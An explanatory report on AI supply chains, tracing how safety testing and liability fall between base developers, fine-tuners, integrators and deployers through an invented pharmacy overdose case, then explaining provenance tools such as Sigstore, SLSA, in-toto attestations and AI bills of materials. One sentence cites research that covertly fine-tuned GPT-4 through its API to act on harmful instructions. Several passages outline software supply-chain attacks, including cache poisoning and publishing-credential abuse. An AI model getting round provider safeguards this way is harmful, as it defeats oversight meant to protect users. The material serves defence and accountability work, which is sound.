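# Tracing Safety Testing and Liability Through the AI Supply Chain

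## The companies in an AI supply chain and what each one tests

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations whose work goes into one AI product. One company trains a large model, others adapt it or build software around it, and a business provides the result to customers or staff. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues observed in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that most AI systems are now built in roughly this way. Dividing the work lowers costs, but it also means that the company that tested a model is often not the one that ships it. When the product hurts someone, it may therefore be unclear whose tests covered the version in use and which company should bear the loss.

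### The pharmacy example

The following case is invented, numbers included.

A *base developer* trains a language model from scratch, using 3×10^24 arithmetic operations. It gives away the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) under an open licence and sells access to a copy on its own servers. It tests the model on 500 prompts about the safe dosing of medicines, records no failures and publishes the result. A *fine-tuner* then uses another 10^20 operations to train the model further on its own data, and tests the new version only for accuracy. An *integrator* builds the fine-tuned model into an application, relying on the base developer's published test for dosing safety. A pharmacy chain, the *deployer*, uses the application, which recommends an overdose that injures a patient. Afterwards someone reruns the same 500 prompts on both models. The base model again fails none,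 and the fine-tuned model fails 12.

The base developer's published test result is still true of the base model. The fine-tuner's extra training used only about one part in 30,000 of the original computation, but the failure rate on these prompts rose from zero to 2.4 per cent after it.

*Upstream* means nearer the base developer and *downstream* nearer the deployer. Real chains are more complicated than a line of four companies, because one company can hold several of these roles and data suppliers join at various points. For example, Hopkins and colleagues describe a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes another firm's model on records from two unrelated hospitals. Authors also use these terms differently. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by changing its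 weights or by adding software around it, so their term includes the fine-tuner and many integrators.

The roles differ in what each company controls, what it can see, and therefore what it is in a position to test.

| Role | Controls | Usually cannot see | Could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Original training, the released weights, its own hosted service | What others do with a downloaded copy | The original model: dangerous abilities, refusals, general skills |
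| Fine-tuner | The added data and training | Much of the original data and methods | The modified model: accuracy on the new task, and safety again |
| Integrator | Standing instructions, filters, connected databases, the interface | How either round of training went | The whole application |
| Deployer | Who uses the application, for what, and with what human check | Most of what is inside the application | The application on its own cases, before and during use |

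There seems to be no good survey of what companies in each role actually test, so this is harder to establish than what they could test. The nearest substitute is an observation by Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, that most evaluations examine either a foundation model (the general-purpose model a base developer makes) in isolation or a finished application as a black box. The steps in between get much less attention. If that is right, the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example was not unusual in checking only that its model was accurate.

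### Weights and API access

A company can use someone else's model in two main ways, and the base developer in the pharmacy example offers both. The company can download the model's weights and run them on its own machines, or it can use an API (application programming interface) to send inputs to the provider's servers and get outputs back.

A company that has a model's weights can examine the model's internals and change almost anything about it. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a company may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one that fine-tunes through an API. But the base developer is less able to monitor the model and has little idea of what happens to it.

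When a provider offers a model through an API, it keeps the model, and the customer cannot look inside it. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, restrict the kinds of fine-tuning it sells, and cut off a customer. These measures don't give it complete control. Williams and colleagues cite research in which experimenters covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API so that it would act on harmful instructions.

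A test result for a hosted model can go out of date because the provider can update the model while customers are using it, whereas a downloaded file stays the same until somebody alters it. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream update may also break downstream products or make them behave unexpectedly. A test run through a hosted service covers both the model and any filters the provider has put around it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, so it may not behave as it did when it passed the test.

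Open models also help companies at the end of the supply chain less than one might expect. Neumann and Singh argue that even where anyone can inspect the model, the software around it may remain opaque. The pharmacy chain receives an application, and although the base model's weights are free to download, its staff can't learn from them what instructions, filters and extra training have been added to the model.

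### What a safety test covers

A safety test covers one model in one configuration, which includes the model's standing instructions, any filters, the tools and databases it can reach, and the settings that control how it selects words. If any of these changes, the old result is evidence about a similar but different system. It may still be good evidence, but someone has to argue that it applies to the changed system.

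The size and choice of the sample also limit what the pharmacy chain can conclude from the result. If the 500 dosing prompts were a random sample of the questions pharmacists ask, zero failures would still be compatible (at the usual 95 per cent confidence) with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or one answer in 170. If the prompts were unlike those questions, the chain could conclude even less.

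Test results from different stages also don't add up to a result for the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected. Once a model has been fine-tuned, nobody can easily separate the effects of the original training from those of the later training. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical case in which the problem comes from how software components interact. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who had a stressful week. A test of the language model alone would probably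 have missed this, since the model responded sensibly to the input it received.

Later companies rely on earlier tests mostly because running their own is expensive. Base developers tend to have more money and more specialists, and one published test can serve every company that builds on the model. A small integrator may have nobody who could write 500 good dosing prompts or grade the answers. An integrator working through an API may also lack the access that some tests need. Relying on earlier tests is sensible as long as the shipped product matches what was tested in the respects that matter. Fine-tuning can change the model in those respects, sometimes with harmless-looking data and without the fine-tuner noticing.

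Some developers give less thought to the models they rely on. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 models that a public database had flagged for security problems, such as files that can run hidden code when a program loads them. They found 3,757 of the models in use, across more than 5,000 projects. They also analysed the recurring patterns in how developers' code loaded and used the models, and found no sign in any pattern of a check on where the model came from. These are security flaws in open-source code, and commercial integrators may be more careful. Still, developers who overlook a public warning about a model seem unlikely to ask whether its dosing test covered the version they downloaded.

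### How much reuse there is

Much of this traffic passes through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The largest family descends from Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

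Both figures are somewhat inflated. Most published models are barely used. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reporting on Hugging Face's summer survey in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), wrote that 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Counts of derivatives also vary by source. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000, about twice the 151,448 in Hugging Face's report that month, as quoted by Constellation Research. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a workable definition, counting a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained them further, compressed them (quantization) or merged them with others, but not if its maker copied only the design or the code.

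*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them descended from 161 base models. A safety test on one popular base model may therefore be the basis for trusting thousands of later models that the testers never saw. Most lineages had at most two generations of fine-tuning. But 42.8 per cent of the models that others had built on were fine-tuned from an earlier model, so a company choosing a model to build on often chooses one that somebody has already altered. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a longer lineage, in which one IBM model has 146 derivatives over five generations. It also found that model descriptions across Hugging Face tended to get shorter from parent to child.

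These counts leave out chains that run entirely through APIs, and they include many hobby projects. A Mozilla survey gives a rough idea of how many developers use open models in products. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reported that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used open models and 51 per cent of those users had put one into production, or about two in five of all developers surveyed.

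### From "many hands" to three questions

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, was an early attempt to sort out responsibility along these chains. It distinguished systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. Brown wanted regulators to require information to flow downstream, so that deployers can meet their legal duties, and upstream, so that a problem reaches whoever can fix it. The paper also discussed what lawyers and ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which harm is hard to attribute to anyone in particular because a small change by one participant can have large effects on the final system.

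Later work has made these worries more precise. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool assembled from other firms' services. The tool's maker has to explain each recommendation but can only combine the explanations its suppliers provide. The explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider. A test summary that passes through three companies plausibly becomes less faithful in a similar way, though the result covers only explanations. Williams and colleagues asked whom to regulate. They expect that rules will have to make base developers guard against later modification, and they would consider direct duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

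In a case like the pharmacy's it is easy to run three different questions together:

- Which model is this?
- Which tests did anyone run on it, and do they still apply?
- Who pays?

The first question is about identity, and software engineers have good tools for answering it. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and an attestation is a signed statement about the file with that fingerprint. These tools can also record that a test took place. Whether the test still applies after a change is a technical judgement, and sometimes the only way to settle it is to rerun the test. Who pays is a legal question, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. Even with perfect records proving that nobody tested the fine-tuned model for dosing safety, four companies could still dispute the bill. A court can also order a company to pay without finding out who tested what.

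### Four legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, usually a duty to pay compensation. The details vary by country, and in the United States by state, but four ideas recur.

*Negligence* is liability for carelessness. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused the harm. Both what the company tested and what a careful company in its position would have tested matter a good deal.

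Under *strict liability* for products, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company can therefore lose even if it took every reasonable care.

*Joint and several liability* applies when several companies are liable for the same harm. The injured person may claim the whole loss from any one of them, and in practice tends to choose one that is solvent and easy to sue.

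*Recourse* is the right of a company that has paid compensation to recover all or part of it from the other liable companies. Suppose three companies are liable for a loss of €90,000 in equal shares, and one of them pays it all. That company can recover €30,000 from each of the other two. If one of those two is bankrupt, the injured person still has the full €90,000, and the remaining companies bear the shortfall.

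## How software security records where a component came from

The parties to a dispute over who should have tested a component first need to agree on which component it was. Software companies have worked on identifying components for years, mostly because attackers keep slipping malicious code into packages that other companies download. Their methods work on any file, but are easier to understand when applied to ordinary software than to a model. The application in the pharmacy example would contain plenty of ordinary software.

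Suppose the integrator's application uses unitconv, a small library (ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing) that converts micrograms to milligrams. Unitconv uses another library, numparse, which picks numbers out of text. Both libraries are fictional, and neither contributed to the overdose.

### Digests, signatures and bills of materials

A hash function computes a file's digest, which has the same length however large the file is. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one byte gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can identify one exact file.

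The integrator can use the digest of unitconv 1.4 to check whether a download is the file it expected. This works only if the digest came from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who has taken over the download server can replace both the file and the digest stored with it. The usual safeguard is a lockfile, a list of package digests that the integrator keeps with its own code. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated compromised servers for 25 package managers, the programs that fetch libraries. Only two, Go and vcpkg, verified every package. Nine more did so if the project had a lockfile, five needed extra steps, and for the other nine a lockfile didn't provide this protection.

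A signature connects a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a linked public key. Signing software combines the file's digest with the private key to produce a short value. Anyone with the public key can then check that the value fits this exact file and was made with the private key.

A signature alone doesn't establish what the signer meant by it. According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, a bare signature might indicate who made a file or that someone considered it fit for some purpose, and the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning in advance. Package registries, the sites that distribute libraries, often sign whatever developers upload. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that this protects against a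 tampered copy on another server, but a release uploaded with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a genuine one. Many package managers don't check signatures. In Ryan's tests, only Go did so by default, and six others could after some configuration.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a product. The integrator's SBOM would include unitconv 1.4 and numparse 0.9, typically with their suppliers and licences. If someone later finds a security flaw in numparse, the integrator can search its SBOMs to see which products contain numparse. An SBOM contains little or no information about how the components were made, and by itself it gives no assurance that the list is right. SLSA compares the SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

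### The parts of an attestation

An attestation puts the signer's meaning in writing. The most widely used format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Simplified, an attestation about unitconv might look like this:

```
envelope
  payload type:      in-toto statement
  payload (the statement):
    subject:         unitconv-1.4.tar.gz, sha256 9f3c...
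    predicate type:  SLSA build provenance, version 1
    predicate:       details of the build
  signature:         made with the build platform's key
```

The *subject* is the file that the statement is about. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the file name is optional. The attestation therefore still applies if the integrator renames the file, but not if anyone changes a byte. A subject can have several digests from different hash functions, and one match is enough, so the two sides have to agree on which functions they accept. Otherwise an attacker could exploit an old, weak one.

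The *predicate* is the content of the claim, and the *predicate type* identifies the format of that content so software can interpret it. The security vendor Xygeni lists predicate types for SBOMs and vulnerability scans, among others. A scan record includes the scanner used, how it was run, the flaws it found and the severity of each. If no existing type fits, SLSA advises inventing one, so predicates can also record other kinds of test results.

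The predicate type is worth checking because registries publish quite different information as attestations. Nesbitt says that npm, the main JavaScript registry, publishes build provenance that identifies the source repository, the exact revision of the code and the build process. PyPI, its Python counterpart, has its own type, which records only which approved publisher uploaded the file.

The *envelope* holds the statement and one or more signatures. Each signature covers the statement, which contains the digest of the file. A verifier checks the signature against a key it trusts, then computes the digest of the file it has received and compares it with the digest in the statement's subject. If it skips the second check, it may accept a valid attestation about a different file.

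### Tying a signature to an identity

Signatures used to depend on developers keeping a private key safe for years, and on everyone else knowing which public key was theirs. Sigstore, a free signing service that several registries now use, replaces the long-lived key with an account the developer already has:

1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. The signer logs in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves the login. An automated build can get a token too, which identifies the build process instead of a person.
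3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate linking that account to the new public key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file or attestation and destroys the private key.
5. The software sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Rekor adds a timestamp.

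A signature can still be verified a year later, long after the certificate has expired, as long as the timestamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The verifier must also check that the account is the one they expected, because anybody with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature.

An attacker who takes over a developer's account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign with it. The developer can detect this from an entry they didn't make in the public log, but only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that if no outside party monitors the logs, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might also go unnoticed.

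Short-lived certificates did not protect against a flaw recently found in Sigstore. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how the flaw let an attacker with one stolen token go on forging signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker could get a timestamp for that signature during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime and then attach both to any later file. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day.

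Signatures can also become less trustworthy over time. Trail of Bits, a security firm, warned in a post in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026) that software signed today might stay in use for 20 years, while its signature might stop being trustworthy within ten. The firm has helped Sigstore support a choice of signing algorithms instead of just one. On 2 December 2026, MeriTalk reported, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to inventory the digital signatures they depend on and move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms. A company that wants to rely on a signed record in a lawsuit many years from now has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the signature may no longer be trustworthy by then.

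Registries have adopted in-toto statements and Sigstore signatures together fairly quickly. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists Homebrew (May 2024), PyPI (November 2024) and Maven Central (January 2025), as well as an NVIDIA catalogue that began signing models in July 2025.

### SLSA provenance

Programmers write source code, and a *build* turns it into the file that others install. SLSA's build provenance is an in-toto predicate that describes one build. The current specification is version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The provenance for unitconv 1.4 would contain roughly the following.

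| Field | What it holds | For unitconv 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Build type | The template that the build followed | The platform's standard release process |
| External parameters | Inputs chosen by whoever started the build | The source repository and the label "v1.4" |
| Internal parameters (optional) | Settings chosen by the platform | The type of machine |
| Resolved dependencies | Files that the build fetched, ideally with digests | The exact revision behind "v1.4", and numparse 0.9 |
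| Builder | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the record | A hosted build service |
| Metadata and by-products (optional) | Run number, times, logs | Run 311, with its log |

The first four fields make up the *build definition*, and the others are details of the run. The label "v1.4" is an external parameter, but someone could later move it to different code. The platform therefore looks up which revision the label points to at build time and records that revision among the resolved dependencies.

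Anyone with permission to start a build can choose the external parameters, so the verifier has to compare them with the expected values. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a case that came to light in October 2026. npm recorded only the name of the repository allowed to publish a package, so if the maintainer renamed or deleted that repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Researchers at Bloom Security tried this on a package of their own. The release came with valid provenance, which correctly gave the second, unofficial repository as the source. A verifier with the right repository on file would have rejected the release, but checking only that the provenance was valid would not have caught the problem. GitHub, which owns npm, has since released fixes.

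The list of resolved dependencies may have gaps, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. If the platform failed to record numparse, unitconv's provenance would still comply.

### What the build levels guarantee

How much a verifier can rely on provenance depends on how hard it would have been to fake. SLSA grades this in levels.

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
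|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or incomplete | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong revision. Forging it is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, by most attackers |

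At level 1 a developer could write the provenance on a laptop. At level 2 the build platform writes most of it and signs it, so the developer can't simply make it up. A determined attacker might still interfere, for example by making one build affect another or stealing the signing key from inside a build. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent both.

Even level 3 depends on trust in the platform, and SLSA states that level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the platform. The verifier decides how far to trust each platform and keeps a list of these decisions. It may accept one company's builds at level 3 and treat another's as level 2, whatever the second company claims.

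The build levels also don't measure the quality of the code. A careless programmer can produce a level 3 library that converts micrograms to milligrams by dividing by 100 instead of 1,000. Version 1.2 added a separate *Source Track*, with its own levels, for how a project writes, reviews and changes its code. The track may make such mistakes less likely, but a high source level doesn't prove that the arithmetic is right.

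### The Verification Summary Attestation

To check provenance properly, someone has to keep a list of trusted platforms, know the right repository for each package and trace its dependencies. Having every customer repeat this would be wasteful, and some can't, because suppliers may want to keep the details of their builds confidential. A Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) lets one party do the checks and sign the result.

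Suppose an auditor checks the ordinary software in the integrator's application and the pharmacy chain wants to rely on the outcome. The auditor's VSA is another in-toto statement, with these fields:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The file that the verifier checked, with its digest | The application, version 2.0 |
| Verifier | Who did the checking, and optionally with which tools | The auditor |
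| Time verified (optional) | When | 3 March |
| Resource URI | The address from which customers should get the file | The integrator's download page |
| Policy | The rules the verifier applied, by address and preferably also by digest | The auditor's release policy |
| Input attestations (optional) | The evidence examined, with digests | Provenance for the application and unitconv |
| Verification result | PASSED or FAILED | PASSED |
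| Verified levels | The highest level in each track, for this file only | Build level 3 |
| Dependency levels (optional) | How many dependencies reached each level | One at level 2, one at level 0 |
| SLSA version (optional) | The edition of the specification that the verifier used | 1.2 |

Before relying on the attestation, the pharmacy chain (or its software) should check the signature, confirm that the key belongs to the auditor, and compare the subject's digest with that of the file it received. It should also confirm the predicate type, the PASSED result and the level. It should compare the resource URI with the address it expected because, for instance, the auditor may have approved a file as a trial version and someone might later offer the same file as the finished product.

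A VSA can comply with the specification without including the date of the check or the evidence behind it, and there is no field for an expiry date. SLSA requires the address of the policy but only recommends its digest. Without the digest, the auditor could rewrite the policy afterwards, and the pharmacy chain would have trouble showing what "PASSED" had meant in March. A customer who wants the date, evidence or digest should ask for those optional fields.

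The VSA saves work by moving trust to the verifier. If the verifier is careless, or an attacker gains control of its signing key, every customer who relies on that verifier makes the same mistake. SLSA warns of this risk and leaves each customer to decide which verifiers to accept.

### Why a level covers only one component

A build level applies to one build of one file. Suppose the three components in the example have these levels:

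| Component | Uses | Its own build level |
|---|---|---|
| The application | unitconv | 3 |
| unitconv | numparse | 2 |
| numparse | nothing else | 0 |

The application is at level 3 even though part of it comes from numparse, which has no provenance. If an attacker replaces numparse with a malicious version before anyone builds the application, a well-protected platform will include the malicious code. The application will still have accurate provenance and qualify for level 3.

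A product's SLSA level is deliberately independent of its dependencies' levels. If a product could reach a level only after all its dependencies had, companies would have to start at the far end of the supply chain and work forwards, and one neglected library could hold up everyone who used it. Some dependency would always fall short, because the compiler that built numparse was itself built by another compiler, and so on. Independent levels let the integrator secure its own build now and start on the riskiest libraries next. The drawback is that "level 3" sounds as if it describes the whole product when it covers only the last step.

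The dependency levels in a VSA provide some of the missing information. The auditor goes through the application's resolved dependencies, finds unitconv, looks up unitconv's provenance and finds numparse there. The resulting VSA shows the application at level 3, one dependency at level 2 and one at level 0. The pharmacy chain now knows that the application has a weak component somewhere.

It doesn't know which one, because the field contains only counts. A level 0 library that draws the menu and one that reads the dose would look identical. The counts can also be too low. If unitconv's provenance omitted numparse, the auditor would probably count one dependency, at level 2, and the product would look better than it is. An empty field means there are no dependencies, whereas a missing field means the verifier makes no claim about them, and a hurried reader could confuse the two.

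Adding up counts from different VSAs is also difficult because the same dependency may be counted more than once. Suppose the auditor saves time by reusing an existing VSA for unitconv, which shows one dependency at level 0. The application also uses numparse directly, and the auditor finds that it is at level 0 too. SLSA requires the auditor to count each dependency once, but the count in the earlier VSA does not identify the library as numparse, so the auditor still has to go back to unitconv's provenance.

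SLSA's *What's new* describes a draft *Dependency Track* that would let producers measure and reduce the risk from other people's code. For now, a customer who needs to know about a particular library must get that library's own attestations as well as the summary.

### What a valid signature proves

When all the checks succeed, they show that someone in control of a particular key or account signed a particular statement about particular bytes, but not that the statement is true. A developer who signs "I scanned this file and found nothing" without running the scan still produces an attestation that passes these checks, though the false statement may have legal consequences for the developer.

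A provenance statement can also be true when the component is harmful, and attackers exploited this repeatedly in 2026. On 11 May, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that they planted files in a storage cache shared between builds and waited for TanStack's own release process to load them. The packages came with valid SLSA provenance, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, so a customer who checked only that the provenance was valid would have installed the malware. SLSA Level 3 requires platforms to prevent one build from poisoning another's cache, so stricter isolation might have stopped this attack.

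In September, an attacker with access to a maintainer's account changed both the source code and the release process of a smaller npm package. The platform then built exactly what the repository contained, so better isolation wouldn't have helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". In June, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, described a similar attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages, in which the attacker used an employee's account to add code without any review. Attestations about the source could help in such cases if customers insist on evidence of review and the attacker can't fake the reviewer too.

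Accurate records didn't prevent the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package, but they helped investigators afterward. The first malicious releases came through the project's real release process and had valid attestations. A later batch had none, because the attackers had uploaded it directly with a leaked credential. Nesbitt notes that investigators could tell the two batches apart by this difference. The attestations therefore helped to establish how the attackers had released each batch.

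These records may be less helpful for working out whom to sue. The signer in an attestation is often an account or an automated process, and SLSA expressly allows pseudonyms. A volunteer who maintains numparse under a nickname can sign every release correctly for years without any user learning the volunteer's legal name. A company that expects to need a supplier's legal identity can ask for it in the contract.

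## Provenance records for models, and how often they exist

A model consists of files, so the integrator can check a model's digest and signature just as it would check unitconv's. The checks work equally well, but they leave more questions unanswered.

Records of earlier tests matter more for a model than for a software library, because people mostly have to run a model to learn how it will answer. A customer can read unitconv's source code, find the line that converts micrograms and see whether it divides by 1,000. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably identify the ones that determine a dose.

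Customers usually can't check a model's provenance by training the model again. Some software projects set up their builds so that anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical file, but training is seldom reproducible in this way. The data may be private, and the run may cost millions. Even with the same data and settings, processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and eventually the weights. Customers therefore rely largely on a company's word about how it trained a model.

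Fine-tuning also hides the connection between versions. If a programmer changes one line of unitconv, comparing the old and new code shows that line. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, and the digests of the base and fine-tuned models are no more alike than those of two unrelated models. Investigators can sometimes detect the relationship from the weights or outputs, but a customer who has only the digests cannot identify it unless someone recorded it.

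Some fine-tuners leave the base model's file unchanged and train a small extra file, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour. The base model's file then still has the digest of the model that passed the 500 dosing prompts, but the pharmacist gets answers from the base model and adapter together. If the integrator checked only the base model's file, it would find a match with the tested model.

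### Signing a whole model

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The weights of Qwen-7B, for instance, are split across eight files, which come with configuration files and code. If the publisher signed each file separately, customers would have to collect and check many signatures, and an attacker might combine genuine files from different versions.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how it works:

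1. The publisher's software computes a digest for each file, or for portions of a file if it is extremely large.
2. The software lists the files and digests in a *manifest*, which takes the form of an in-toto statement.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, through Sigstore or with a traditional key, and stores the signature separately from the model's own files.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

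The method works for any model format because the signature is separate. A customer who needs only some of the files can check just those.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models and recommended that every training pipeline sign its models by default. The Coalition, an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft staff, says NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but Sigstore's own list of adopters gives the date as July 2025.

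A signed manifest identifies a model and its publisher but doesn't describe how the model was trained or tested. The Coalition wants publishers to add that information in stages. A company would start by signing its files, then link each fine-tuned model's signature to the original model's, and finally add signed statements that software can check against a customer's rules. These statements could cover the training process and its inputs, or a property of the model such as its benchmark score. Sigstore likewise described signed datasets and trusted provenance as future steps. Suppliers will adopt these stages at different speeds, so a customer with an elaborate checking system may still receive only a name and some digests.

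After fine-tuning a model, the fine-tuner has to sign it again. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that the fine-tuner can pass on information it verified about the original model. This helps readers trace the model's lineage, but it can mislead them about test results. A result such as "no failures in 500 prompts" applies to the base model, which is identified by its digest. If the fine-tuner repeats the result under its own signature without that digest, a reader could easily think it applies to the new model.

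A signature could help the base developer show that the model in the pharmacy's application was not the one it released, but the fine-tuner's signature would tie the fine-tuner to the model that failed 12 prompts. The Coalition's other claim, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", therefore goes much too far.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, can supply the missing description. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were originally designed for ordinary software.

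SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2026) report in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that a working group considered 103 candidate fields. The final AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required, and the Dataset profile has 18, six of them required. The group kept the required set small so that real projects could fill it in. All five required AI fields come from SPDX's general profiles, so a record can be valid without any information specific to AI.

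CycloneDX calls its version an ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials) and has supported it since version 1.5. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, shows how to fill one in. Each format has somewhere to put the information that the pharmacy chain would want:

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX ML-BOM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A relationship that links the model to its ancestor | A "pedigree" section that lists ancestors and any known descendants |
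| Training data | A "trained on" link to a dataset with its own record, covering origin, collection, biases and sensitive data | A list of datasets in the model card, either described there or linked to separate records |
| Test results | A field for metrics, and a "tested on" link to a dataset | Benchmarks and metrics in the model card |
| Safety risk | A grade from low to serious, and a field for limitations | No overall grade, but sections for technical limitations, ethical considerations and fairness |

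SPDX's grade makes it easy to filter out risky models, but a grade of "low" is only as informative as the assessment behind it. A fine-tuner could copy the grade from the base model, or assess the risk of offensive language without considering doses. A test result with an identifiable set of prompts would be far more useful to the pharmacy chain than a grade.

In either format, a missing test result may mean that the developer ran no test, or that it ran one and did not record it.

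A completed base-model field can also be too vague. In one of the guide's examples, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 names the original as its ancestor and gives its publisher and address, but no revision or digest. If Meta later changed the files at that address, a reader couldn't tell which version the fine-tuner had started from, or whether a published test covered it.

### A record for the pharmacy example

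Using CycloneDX's headings, the fine-tuner could have written something like this (simplified):

```
component
  type:          machine-learning-model
  name:          the fine-tuned model, version 1
  manufacturer:  the fine-tuner
  digest:        sha256 7be1...
pedigree
  ancestor:      the base model, sha256 c04d...
  change:        further training, 10^20 operations
datasets
  fine-tuning:   private data, sha256 51fa...
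quantitative analysis
  accuracy:      the score, and which test set
considerations
  limitation:    dosing safety not tested after fine-tuning
signature:       made with the fine-tuner's key
```

The base model's result on the 500 prompts is absent because it belongs in the base model's own record, which the integrator can find through the ancestor's digest. The digest of the private data commits the fine-tuner to one dataset without revealing its contents. In a later dispute, an expert with access to the data could check whether it matches the digest.

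The line about dosing safety would have been the most useful to the integrator, but a fine-tuner is probably least likely to write it. The headings for benchmarks and metrics cover only what somebody measured, so a test that nobody ran has to be described in ordinary words under limitations, where software may not detect it.

The signature shows who vouched for this record, but the fine-tuner could still have left out a second dataset. Some research tools try to make the record depend less on the developer's honesty and memory. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions one of them, AIBoMGen, among related work. AIBoMGen generates and signs the bill of materials during training, with digests of the datasets and details of the computing environment.

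### Passing statements along the chain

If each component has a signed record, software can work out what a statement about one component implies for another. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose a way to do this, called Trusted AI Bill of Materials. The method divides an AI system into parts and records how each part came from others. Datasets and training code produce weights, and the weights, a configuration and the code that runs the model make up the finished system. The producers version and sign every part and the links between parts.

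Suppose someone discovers a security flaw in a library the fine-tuner used for training. The software bill of materials for the fine-tuner's training code lists the library, so a program can trace the flaw from the library to the training code, then to the fine-tuned weights, and then to every application that contains them. The integrator would get a warning even if it had never heard of the library.

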